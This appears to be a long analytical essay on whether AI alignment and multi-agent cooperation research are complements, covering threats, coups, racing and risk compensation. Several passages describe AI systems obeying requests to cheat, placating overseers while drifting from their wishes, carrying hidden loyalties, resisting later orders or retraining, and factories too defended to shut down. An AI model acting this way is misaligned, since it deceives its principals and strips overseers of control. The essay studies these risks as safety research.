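The other half of the fault tree faces a harder objection to answer. A faithful agent knows that it may have misunderstood its principal, and the best time to check is just before an act it cannot undo. Clifton and colleagues agree that an agent should consult its principal whenever it can. This would probably work in the lease negotiation, since the parties have a month and the landlord can be reached by phone.

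Consultation can fail, however, because the principal has no better information than the agent. In the demand game, a principal who also thinks the other side is equally likely to make a hard or a moderate demand will approve the hard demand. Her answer is sensible, but the outcome is still 20 each. She needed a way to learn or influence what the other side would do.

Asking the principal can also come too late. Clifton and colleagues worry that developers or early AI systems might settle, long before any dispute arises, on designs that cannot solve information and commitment problems. The options the principal would have chosen are then gone by the time the agent asks. A catastrophe might also cut people off from the systems acting for them. Or the AI may have changed the principal's judgement, as with the landlord and his evening reports, so that he approves something he would once have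 been ashamed to approve.

Asking for permission also puts a principal at a disadvantage if the other side's agent does not ask. While the landlord's assistant waits for his reply, the baker's assistant can announce a binding demand and leave him the smaller share. Each principal may then be tempted to let an agent act without permission, although both would be better off if both agents had to ask. If the payoffs match those in the table, with "ask first" as the moderate choice and "act at once" as the hard one, the principals are playing the demand game themselves. An agreement that agents must pause before irreversible acts would help them both, and designing one that each side can verify is a task for multi-agent safety research.

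Within the tree, single-agent alignment and multi-agent safety research are substitutes, because either can prevent the conflict. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent lacks some ability or misreads its principal, and a 20% chance that consultation then fails. The chance of unendorsed conflict is 6%. Better cooperative abilities that cut the 30% to 15% would lower that chance by three percentage points. But alignment researchers also try to make AI systems check with people before drastic acts. If they first cut the 20% to 10%, the same improvement in abilities would lower the chance of conflict by only one and a half points.

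These figures are invented, and they may understate the risk because the urgency that keeps two agents from finding a deal can also keep them from consulting people. If consultation fails in 60% of the cases in which an agent has already gone wrong, the chance of conflict is 18%. How much work alignment research leaves to other fields therefore depends largely on whether agents still check with people when time is short and a rival may act first.

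### Threats against what people value

Alignment may also make the remaining conflicts more damaging. The landlord's hint about the oven permit works on the baker's assistant because the assistant cares whether her shop stays open. An assistant that cared only about getting a contract signed would have served her badly, but threats to her shop would not have influenced it.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an AI system that controls important financial resources and has learned what people want by observing them. A rival AI system that wants those resources has a reason to threaten whatever the first system cares about most. Since the first system cares about human preferences, the most effective threat might be to kill people. If the first system wanted only paperclips, the stock example of an AI goal that means nothing to people, the rival would threaten to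 destroy paperclips instead. Kokotajlo concludes that if a value-aligned system ended up in fights with other systems everywhere, we would wish we had built the paperclip maker.

Giving in to a threat is a loss, but the worst outcomes come when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. Once the victim has refused, a rational threatener would prefer not to punish it, because doing so gains nothing and usually leaves the threatener worse off. But the threatener may have committed in advance to punishing refusal, to make the threat credible, while the victim has committed never to give in, and they may learn of each other's commitments too late. This is the commitment race again, with human lives at stake. Baumann proposes giving an AI system a harmless decoy goal for others to threaten.

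Even a small chance of such an outcome can change the sign of the cross-effect. In the earlier example where solving alignment alone achieves most of the value, *x* was 0.9, *y* was 0.5 and the cross-effect was −0.4. Suppose that solving alignment but not the interaction problems now leaves a 1% chance of a carried-out threat with a value of −50, on a scale where complete success has a value of 1. Then *x* falls to about 0.39. If *y* and *z* stay the same, the cross-effect rises to about +0.1, making the two lines of research complements. If the threat had a value of −10 instead, *x* would be about 0.79 and they would still be substitutes. People who worry most about extreme suffering tend to choose values like −50, which helps explain why the Center on Long-Term Risk puts so much weight on conflict.

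That calculation assumes that misaligned systems are safe from threats of this kind, which there are two reasons to doubt. A system that has learned a distorted version of human values may still care whether people suffer, so a rival could threaten it in the same way. A rival could also threaten people directly, without an aligned AI system as the target, because people can pay ransoms themselves for as long as they control anything worth extorting. Both points lower *z*, and they also lower *y* unless cooperation research would protect people even when alignment has failed. If *y* and *z* fall by the same amount, the cross-effect does not change. The case for complements from threats therefore requires that solving the interaction problems would prevent more harm from threats when the systems are aligned than when they are not, but it does not require misaligned systems to be immune to threats.

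## What people do with AI that reliably obeys them: conflict, power and racing

A fight that leaves the shop empty is an unendorsed conflict, because the baker and the landlord would both regret it. In other cases, people choose the harmful action. A landlord may order his assistant to ruin the baker, a general may want machines that will help him overthrow the government, and a company may release a dangerous product because its rival is about to release one. Better intent alignment does not stop these people, and it gives them more reliable tools.

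Such harms lower the value of solving alignment, but that alone does not make alignment and multi-agent research complements. Suppose solving alignment makes coups more likely, which lowers the value of the outcome by 0.2 in the four-outcome model whether or not researchers have also solved the interaction problems. Solving both is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and solving alignment alone is worth *x* − 0.2. Once alignment is solved, solving the interaction problems still adds 1 − *x*, so the cross-effect is unchanged. Misuse is therefore a reason to consider the two complements only if multi-agent research would prevent some of it. If only a law or treaty would prevent it, alignment makes that law or treaty more valuable but does not change the value of multi-agent research.

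### Orders that a person might refuse

A coup needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and broadcast technicians, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn someone. People who worry about AI-enabled coups argue that capable AI systems could do much of these people's work, and that obedient ones would do it for whoever commands them. Plotters would then need far fewer people to cooperate. The plotters might be leaders who deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, insiders at an AI company who train a hidden loyalty into systems that others use, or a small group that keeps the most capable systems for itself.

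This argument assumes that AI systems will carry out orders that people would refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned the reported number in cents for each roll, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave the job to a simple program.

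| How the participant produced the reports | Share of participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The 597 participants in this study could not choose whether to delegate, but a second study of 801 people who could choose produced very similar results. The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without asking for one.

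In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and researchers gave these to human participants and to language models. When an instruction asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. In another version, participants could hide earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models obeyed about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two versions, the human participants obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such requests, although they lost money by refusing. The instructions were hardly more dishonest when people wrote them for machines, so most of the extra cheating came from the machines obeying more often.

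The experiments show that refusal by people is a real check, and that these models mostly did not refuse. However, the models are old, and lying about a die roll is very different from firing on a crowd. The experiments do not show how strong the check would be in a coup.

An obvious reply is that developers can train AI systems to refuse. Köbis and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding messages to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases, but the three newer models still usually cheated on the die rolls. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, but a developer would have to write such a ban in advance for every kind of wrongdoing. Training can do better. In the consulting experiments by Shen and colleagues, with no such ban in place, a lone Claude agent refused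 to target vulnerable borrowers.

A system that refuses its principal is not simply intent aligned, so this reply requires some value alignment as well. Refusal works best against a customer who rents a system from a developer, and less well against the developer or a government with the developer's cooperation, because whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Customers may not want refusals. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its record of past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

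Misaligned AI can also deter someone planning a coup. A general who puts AI systems in control of his army has to trust them to hand the country over afterwards, and systems with their own aims would be well placed to keep it. A careful general would wait until he could trust them. Solving alignment would remove the danger that a reckless general loses the country to AI, but it would also remove the careful general's reason to wait.

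The safeguards against coups are mostly legal and institutional. Governments can require several people to approve any change to a system's loyalties, let outsiders test for hidden loyalties, and insist that military systems obey the law rather than a particular commander. Multi-agent research can help less, for example by showing whether AI systems that serve a parliament and a court could reliably check those that serve the army.

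### Many owners of obedient AI

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) worries less about one person having obedient AI than about many people having it. Herd assumes, for two reasons, that the first aligned AGI systems will follow their owners' orders instead of pursuing everyone's good. The people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's, and obedience seems easier to achieve than value alignment, partly because the owner can correct mistakes along the way.

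Herd also assumes that the first owner will not prevent others from building AGI. Prevention would require a "pivotal act", such as sabotaging every rival project and watching the world for new ones. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI won't be powerful enough to do this cleanly, and the attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. The owner may also become too afraid to go through with it.

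More and more people would then own AGI that can improve itself. Any of them could tell their system to hide while it increases its intelligence and builds weapons, and then to strike. Herd thinks that whoever does this first will probably win, and compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. The most ruthless owner could strike even if the others hoped for peace, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

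The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many owners there are. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. With five owners, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is about 39%. With fifty, it is over 99%. Herd makes the same point with nuclear weapons, which the world has survived so far with only nine nuclear-armed states. Herd thinks a handful of governments with obedient AGI could also survive for a time. If they had similar values, they might act together to stop others from building it.

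After discussing the post with commenters, Herd came to think the danger of proliferation was so obvious that the first group to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. Herd hoped that governments would instead declare a moratorium, share the benefits of AGI and use their obedient systems to solve value alignment. Herd thinks obedient AI is achievable but was unsure about continuing to help build it before working out the consequences.

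The weakest premise is that the first attacker wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, examined it in a draft paper on whether one AGI or several will shape the future. In their basic model, the first AGI disempowers the second if preparing an attack takes less time than the second AGI's lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. Suppose the second needs 3 days to prepare a defence. If it is 60 days behind, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare succeeds, but if it is 15 days behind, an attack that takes 30 days comes too late. More projects mean shorter lags, so proliferation should make a successful first strike harder. That counts against Herd, but only if the defender knows that it has to prepare, and Herd's attacker hides. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, in which case the attacker wins whatever the lag.

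Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several AGIs as insurance against misalignment. If each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant AGI is probably hostile, while a large population almost certainly includes some allies. People no longer need this insurance once every AGI is reliably aligned, but the drawback the two concede, lasting conflict among the AGIs, remains. If alignment means obedience, a single dominant AGI also has a drawback, because its owner then rules everyone else.

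Among the arguments about misuse, Herd's gives multi-agent research the largest role. The owners would need ways to detect a secret build-up, make promises that rivals can check and defend themselves together, but Herd reported that none of the coordination methods suggested by commenters seemed workable. Alignment makes such methods more valuable because it puts powerful systems into more hands (the deployment effect). Limiting the number of owners would also help, but it would require treaties and export controls, which also depend on governments being able to check that others comply.

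### A danger that rivals share

Misaligned AI threatens its builders as well as everyone else, so a government that fears losing control of its own systems has a reason to go slowly and to want its rivals to do the same. Solving alignment would remove that reason.

Alignment problems sometimes delay AI companies. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Better alignment methods would presumably have let OpenAI release the model on schedule. But the case shows only that one company held back its own product. For the argument to work, rivals must hold back too, or at least not use the delay to overtake OpenAI.

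A small game shows when companies would race. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both race or both hold back, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races has some chance of causing an accident that leaves both with nothing.

Whatever the other does, each company does better by holding back if this chance is above 60% and by racing if it is below 37.5%. Between those values, each does best by copying the other, so both might race or both might hold back.

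| Accident risk for each company that races | What both do | Expected payoff for each | Gain for each from a binding agreement to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Hold back | 50 | 0 |
| 30% | Race | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 5% | Race | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| 0% | Race | 50 | 0 |

Cutting the accident risk from 65% to 30% halves the companies' expected payoffs, because they no longer have a reason to be careful and the remaining risk is still high. Reducing the risk further reverses this loss. Alignment and agreements between the rivals are therefore complements at first and substitutes later. An agreement keeps some value even at 0% accident risk if racing does other harm. For example, if a race also brought a risk of war that lowered each company's expected payoff by 10, both would still race without an agreement, and an agreement would be worth 10 to each.

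*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same three ranges of hazard in a more realistic model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. At low hazard, firms that are level cannot sustain a joint slowdown in any equilibrium of the type the paper studies. At intermediate hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

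*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Companies have a reason to slow down because taking longer reduces the danger. The main scenario assumes that they spend half their computing power on capability research, which gives a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the risk at that speed were below about 12%, they would spend more than half even with no prize for coming first, because they are impatient and each neglects the danger to the others.

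Alignment research may also discourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that faster safety progress makes pacing more likely. This seems to contradict its result about hazard, but the two results concern different effects of alignment research in the model. Making it less dangerous to run ahead of safety encourages racing, while helping safety catch up sooner favours pacing. Faster safety progress probably has this effect because firms that pace themselves advance only as fast as safety does, so they give up less by waiting when safety advances quickly. On this reading, the worrying methods are those that would only make a reckless release less harmful.

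The shared-danger argument also depends on people seeing the danger. If misaligned systems behave well until they are powerful, rivals will race anyway, and unsolved alignment will add danger without slowing them down.

### When safer AI raises the total risk

Suppose three companies each launch a product with a 10% risk of a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is 27%. Better alignment cuts the risk to 4% per launch, so seven more companies decide that launching is safe enough. With ten launches, the chance of at least one accident rises to 34%. To keep it at 27%, the risk per launch would have to fall to about 3.1%.

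The general name for this is risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, draft) analyzes when it happens in a race between two states. Each state's knowledge of a new technology grows in steps. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely and be certain that it will work. If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity.

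In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version has a disaster risk of more than about 20% per deployment, neither state uses it before reaching full knowledge. The leader waits, and the two deploy the weaker version if the other catches up. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, they use the most powerful version if they are level. Below about 17%, each uses the most powerful version it has at every stage. The overall chance of disaster jumps each time the risk per deployment falls below one of these thresholds, even though each deployment is safer.

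The paper proves the result for two evenly matched states, provided the weaker version is safe enough and performs neither too well nor too badly. While the stronger version's risk is at or above a certain threshold, the states use only the weaker one, and making the stronger one safer has no effect until its risk falls below the threshold. Just below it, the states switch to the stronger version and total risk jumps. Further safety improvements then lower total risk. Safer technology therefore raises total risk when the stronger version's danger had kept the states from using it and the improvement takes its risk just below the threshold. It lowers total risk if they were already using the stronger version or if the improvement is large enough.

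Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several, so a real race could be worse. They also assume a shared disaster is worse for each state than losing the race. In the model, less enmity never raises the overall risk. But safety improvements are more likely to backfire between rivals who dislike each other only moderately, because bitter enemies would already be deploying their riskiest technology. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or make the weaker version safer so that states choose it over the powerful one.

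An older model gives a more favourable picture of alignment research. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability, which varies from team to team, and chooses how careful to be. Care costs speed. The team whose ability minus care is highest wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely a disaster is. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

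1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity from 0 to 1, and *μ* measures how much ability varies compared with the speed that a team loses by being completely careful.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider safer technology, but their formula can represent an alignment method that halves the speed lost to full safety. Such a method has the same effect as doubling *μ*. The table starts from *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1.

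| | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 80% |
| Full safety costs half as much speed | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity falls by half | 0% | 60% |
| Both | 0% | 20% |

With two teams, either improvement is enough, so the two are substitutes. With five teams, they are complements, because each improvement alone removes 20 points of risk and both together remove 60. In this model, reducing how much safety sets a team back never makes the race more dangerous. As far as racing goes, alignment research that lets companies be careful without falling behind is therefore a safer choice than research that only makes a reckless release less likely to end badly.

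The number and position of the rivals also matter. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that a state just behind its rival may take the greatest risks, if it hates losing and its weaker technology still has a decent chance of success. Similarly, in the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also adjusted to what their opponents had just done. If only the leader has an alignment method, a rival just behind may therefore still take dangerous risks.

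### Changing what researchers aim for

Some researchers conclude that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it. An AI system that does what its user wants can help the user build a dangerous one. Tools that explain how a model works also help its developer improve it faster, and truthful answers can help people with harmful plans. Companies also quickly turn alignment methods into better products, which tends to bring more powerful AI sooner. Earlier arrival is not always bad, since AGI that arrives later may have far more spare computing power to exploit. These researchers therefore argue that alignment researchers need a social model, an explicit account of who will use their results and for what.

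This applies to multi-agent research too. A protocol that lets two assistants trust each other also helps two companies fix prices. The risk of misuse is more a reason to choose projects carefully within either field than to prefer one field to the other.

A more radical proposal is to abandon intent alignment as the goal and instead align AI with the values that a society settles on through democratic decisions and its legal system. One reason is that intent-aligned systems with different owners will fight for those owners. Another is that if obedient AI comes first, the people who have it would gain power from it and would have a motive to block a version that answers to everyone.

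One critic replied that powerful AI trained by current methods would end up seeking power whatever goal people gave it. The proposal's defender answered that this applies just as much to intent alignment, and perhaps more, because one person's instructions are less complete and less carefully written than a society's laws. Another respondent agreed that obedient AI is seriously dangerous, but saw this as a reason to plan for what comes after intent alignment. The defender went further and argued that work which brings intent alignment closer does more harm than good.

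The dangers described so far are not enough to support that claim. So long as solving both problems is better than solving only the interaction problems, alignment progress can do harm only if *x* is below *z*, meaning that obedient AI in a world unprepared for it is worse than misaligned AI in the same world. This is the case in the earlier example where alignment alone backfires. Someone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone will find this hard to believe, unless they think a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction. It may be plausible to someone who expects misaligned AI to be clumsy and easy to catch.

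### Rules for companies and tools to check them

Racing between companies is mainly a problem for law and policy. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies finish the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on how much computing power each may spend on capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Without that limit, raising every company's spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would cut the risk only to about 54%. The scenario is built on other people's judgements, so the exact figures mean little, but the comparison suggests that more alignment work would reduce the risk from racing much less than a common limit would.

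A single company cannot replace such a rule. Gan finds that if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, the accord leaves the race as fast as before, because each company still gains as much by going faster. The race would end without a speed limit if every company published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could get ahead, but real companies publish late and keep much to themselves.

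Rival countries have no common government to impose rules on them, so an agreement between them has to be worth keeping for each side. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for leading is large, this works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

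Both kinds of agreement need some way to check who is keeping them. Multi-agent research can help most with races by developing such checks, for example methods that let one country's AI systems inspect another's without stealing its secrets. But more openness can also make a race worse. In the two-team race with a 50% risk, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 67% risk if each team knows its own ability, and also if everyone knows everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, takes fewer precautions. Gan notes, however, that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a joint slowdown. Inspection therefore seems most useful alongside an agreement to slow down, and it may do harm without one.

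## Whether aligned AI systems could solve cooperation problems for us

Farmers who drain their well, companies that race and a landlord who loses his tenant would all have been better off with an agreement. Some people expect AI systems to produce such agreements once the systems are loyal and capable enough. This is the main argument for treating alignment and multi-agent research as substitutes, and it depends on four premises.

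1. An aligned AI system wants what its principal wants.
2. Principals prefer a deal to waste or ruin.
3. Capable AI systems can design treaties, binding commitments and successor systems at least as well as human researchers can.
4. They can do so before anyone causes irreversible damage.

If all four premises hold, solving alignment alone achieves nearly everything (*x* is close to 1) and separate research on cooperation adds little. People often leave out the premise about timing, although much of the disagreement depends on it.

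### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the best-known story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other in materials, construction, power and robots until, as a group, they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.

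People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so regulators struggle to show that anyone is being harmed. Even company boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or only placating them. By the time everyone is sure of the harm, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending stays the same. He calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if different people take the lead or if someone wanders off and has to catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than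 to persuade one member.

He infers that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete. He describes the two kinds of intervention as complementary. One reader who greatly admired the post doubted its assumption that companies always adopt the most efficient method, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to full automation.

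### Which decision goes wrong?

Christiano challenged the story in the comments by asking which decision an aligned company would get wrong. He argued that software aligned with its shareholders can automate and trade as fast as any rival and still give them the proceeds. It would openly warn the board if the economy was heading for disaster, and if food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food as to build factories. The systems in the story do none of this, so Christiano concluded that they are badly misaligned and that the story is dangerous only to the extent that they are.

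Critch replied with a hypothetical automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Each company drifts away from what its owners value, with their approval at every step.

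Christiano calls a system that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". Christiano and Critch disagree partly about whether small errors accumulate. If a company's conduct drifts from what its board wants by one percentage point per quarter, it will be 40 points off after ten years without meetings. But if the software notices the drift and reverses half of the accumulated drift every quarter, the gap never exceeds two points. Critch wrote that he doubted nearly aligned systems would reliably correct themselves in this way.

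Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a few people can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned to begin with, and competition causes the harm by removing an easy safeguard. If a check-in takes as much work as a large part of the original training, the system has a serious alignment problem from the start.

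Critch also argued that companies and cultures that care only about growth will overtake those that care about people. Christiano thought caring about people would slow growth too little for that to happen. He gave the example of a person who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. By his estimate, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third, and the person ends up nearly 7,000 times richer.

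Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. In his example, a growth-minded subculture makes its country more productive, the rival country copies it to keep up, and the two subcultures then cooperate with each other better than their countries do. Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less because both would gain. But companies that care about their shareholders could make the same deal, so this does not explain why companies that don't would win.

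### A million systems that are 99.99% safe

Critch's more general complaint was that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch prefers to treat it as a matter of degree, and he warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If each system has a 99.99% chance of never failing, the chance that a million systems all avoid failure is 0.9999^1,000,000, or almost zero, assuming that they fail independently. If a single failure is also enough to cause a disaster, then disaster is almost certain. The result can be very different without these assumptions. If the million systems are copies of one model that either has a dangerous flaw or does not, the chance that all of them are safe is 99.99%. If failures are independent but a disaster requires 200 of them, about 100 systems will fail on average,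 and the chance of 200 or more failures is less than one in a quadrillion.

However, these two changes work against each other. A shared flaw or contact between systems, as in the attack on Hugging Face, makes it far easier for 200 systems to fail together.

Critch made a similar calculation in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), an earlier overview of research fields. To be just 55% sure that a million operations all avoid some terrible outcome, we would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each. The figure is correct under the same two assumptions.

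Critch also considered harm that adds up, such as pollution. To keep the total from a million operations below 100 units, each must cause less than 0.0001 units on average. Critch's figure of 0.00001 is ten times stricter than necessary. This calculation doesn't need either assumption, and it fits the production web, whose factories gradually use up land and water. But it is not a reason to prioritise cooperation research over alignment, because people could keep the total down either by making each system less harmful or by getting all the companies to accept a common limit.

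### Letting the systems write the treaty

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher who commented on the post, accepted much of Critch's reasoning, including that systems that can't make deals may push each other into cutting corners on safety, while systems that can may agree to stay careful. But she pointed out that people could ask the uncooperative but aligned systems to design cooperative ones. She added that the uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same.

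In the farmers' well example, suppose a pumping system can adopt a rule that its neighbour can verify: pump moderately if the neighbour has the same rule, and heavily otherwise. If the neighbour adopts the rule with probability *p* and otherwise pumps heavily, a system that adopts it earns 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and one that refuses earns 1. If adopting the rule doesn't itself reduce earnings, the system does better by adopting it whenever *p* is above zero. If adopting it reduces earnings by 0.1, *p* must be above 5%.

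The result is less favourable when the two sides want different agreements. In the earlier game of hard and moderate demands, an agent that expects a soft rival does better by refusing such a rule. Kosoy's argument is therefore strongest for problems like the well, where both sides gain from the same deal, and weaker for disputes over how to divide the gains. She called it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation, but thought the question needed more research.

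Similarity between AI systems might help them cooperate. If a few developers train most of them, opposing sides may use copies of the same model. In the demand game, a copy that knows its opponent will choose exactly as it does gets 20 if it is hard and 50 if it is moderate, so it should be moderate. But copies that serve different principals have different instructions and information, so they may not choose alike, and rival governments are unlikely to use the same model.

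Another commenter argued that the most important agreements need only a few parties. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over 40% of the world's output, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. The commenter argued that honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that uncontrolled competition was likely to kill them, and that those leaders could force a slowdown. The commenter thought aligning each system with its own user would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to extinction this century, and about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

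The advisers also have to judge conflict well. Critch describes a "flash war" in which a false alarm triggers two countries' automated retaliation. In one commenter's version, each country's loyal AI recommends a hair-trigger threat in good faith, its leaders agree, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

The commenter who trusted the advisers replied that an AI system with control of nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a risk and warn its leaders. The answer was that leaders might assume that systems that excel at other work are also good at forecasting these risks. If leaders did judge the systems correctly, it might be because earlier cooperation research had given them realistic tests. Such research helps people decide when to delegate, so it becomes more valuable as capable, loyal systems become available.

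In AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, the most advanced American and Chinese systems jointly design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, even against later orders or retraining. Such a system could solve the commitment problem that makes a weakening state fight early, because neither side could break the treaty.

A new AI system built to enforce a treaty between two countries would make any mistake in the treaty permanent. Each country would have to make sure that the other had not built a hidden loyalty into the system. If the AI systems that designed it were misaligned, people could end up with a perfectly enforced treaty that served those AI systems.

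### People whom no system represents

The argument for leaving cooperation to aligned systems depends on everyone whose interests matter having such a system. The upstairs tenant in the lease example had no one representing her, and even a perfect bargain among principals can be terrible for people left out of it.

Even principals can lose out, depending on how their AI systems interpret what they want. One commenter on Critch's post noted that companies usually try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting the people who own them. A shareholder may live next to a company factory that poisons the river, or own shares in a rival that the company drives out of business. An AI system that faithfully serves such a company could therefore leave its owners worse off.

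People now often call the broader worry gradual disempowerment. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to treat people well. If AI takes over most of these roles, that reason weakens, even if every system obeys its owner. This could happen without anyone planning it, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

Aligned AI could help people see this happening and organise against it. But someone who has lost her income has less to bargain with, however good her assistant is. Even if principals prefer a deal to ruin, that preference doesn't protect her if the companies and governments doing the bargaining no longer need her.

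As with misuse, this danger makes the two lines of research complements only if multi-agent research would reduce it, and some of that research might make it worse. Critch warned that teaching fleets of machines to cooperate could help them cooperate without people and gradually leave people disenfranchised. Sharing the income from AI and protecting people's votes are mostly political tasks. The most relevant technical work is on ways for large numbers of people to direct AI systems together.

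### Would companies solve alignment anyway?

Critch argued in 2020 that the world would not lack people working on alignment, because companies need products that do what customers want and will pay for the research themselves. He scored research fields out of ten for how much they help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction and for how neglected they were or would be, though he called the scores entirely subjective.

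| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching machines what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents together by reward) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable to people) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
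| Accountability (holding people responsible for what AI does) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's scores don't always favour multi-agent over single-agent work. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2, because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast machines. He gave one of the highest scores to interpretability, which is usually part of single-agent safety.

Critch also thought that progress on alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time for treaties. That follows if companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed standard of reliability, because better alignment methods then change only the release date. Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, better methods also make the released systems more reliable. Critch thought companies decided mainly on reliability.

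Christiano argued for continuing to add alignment researchers because few people were working on the problem, a research field takes time to grow, and AI might progress too fast for a late start to succeed. He also expected companies to be satisfied with systems that look good to their customers and auditors, which is a lower standard than being safe.

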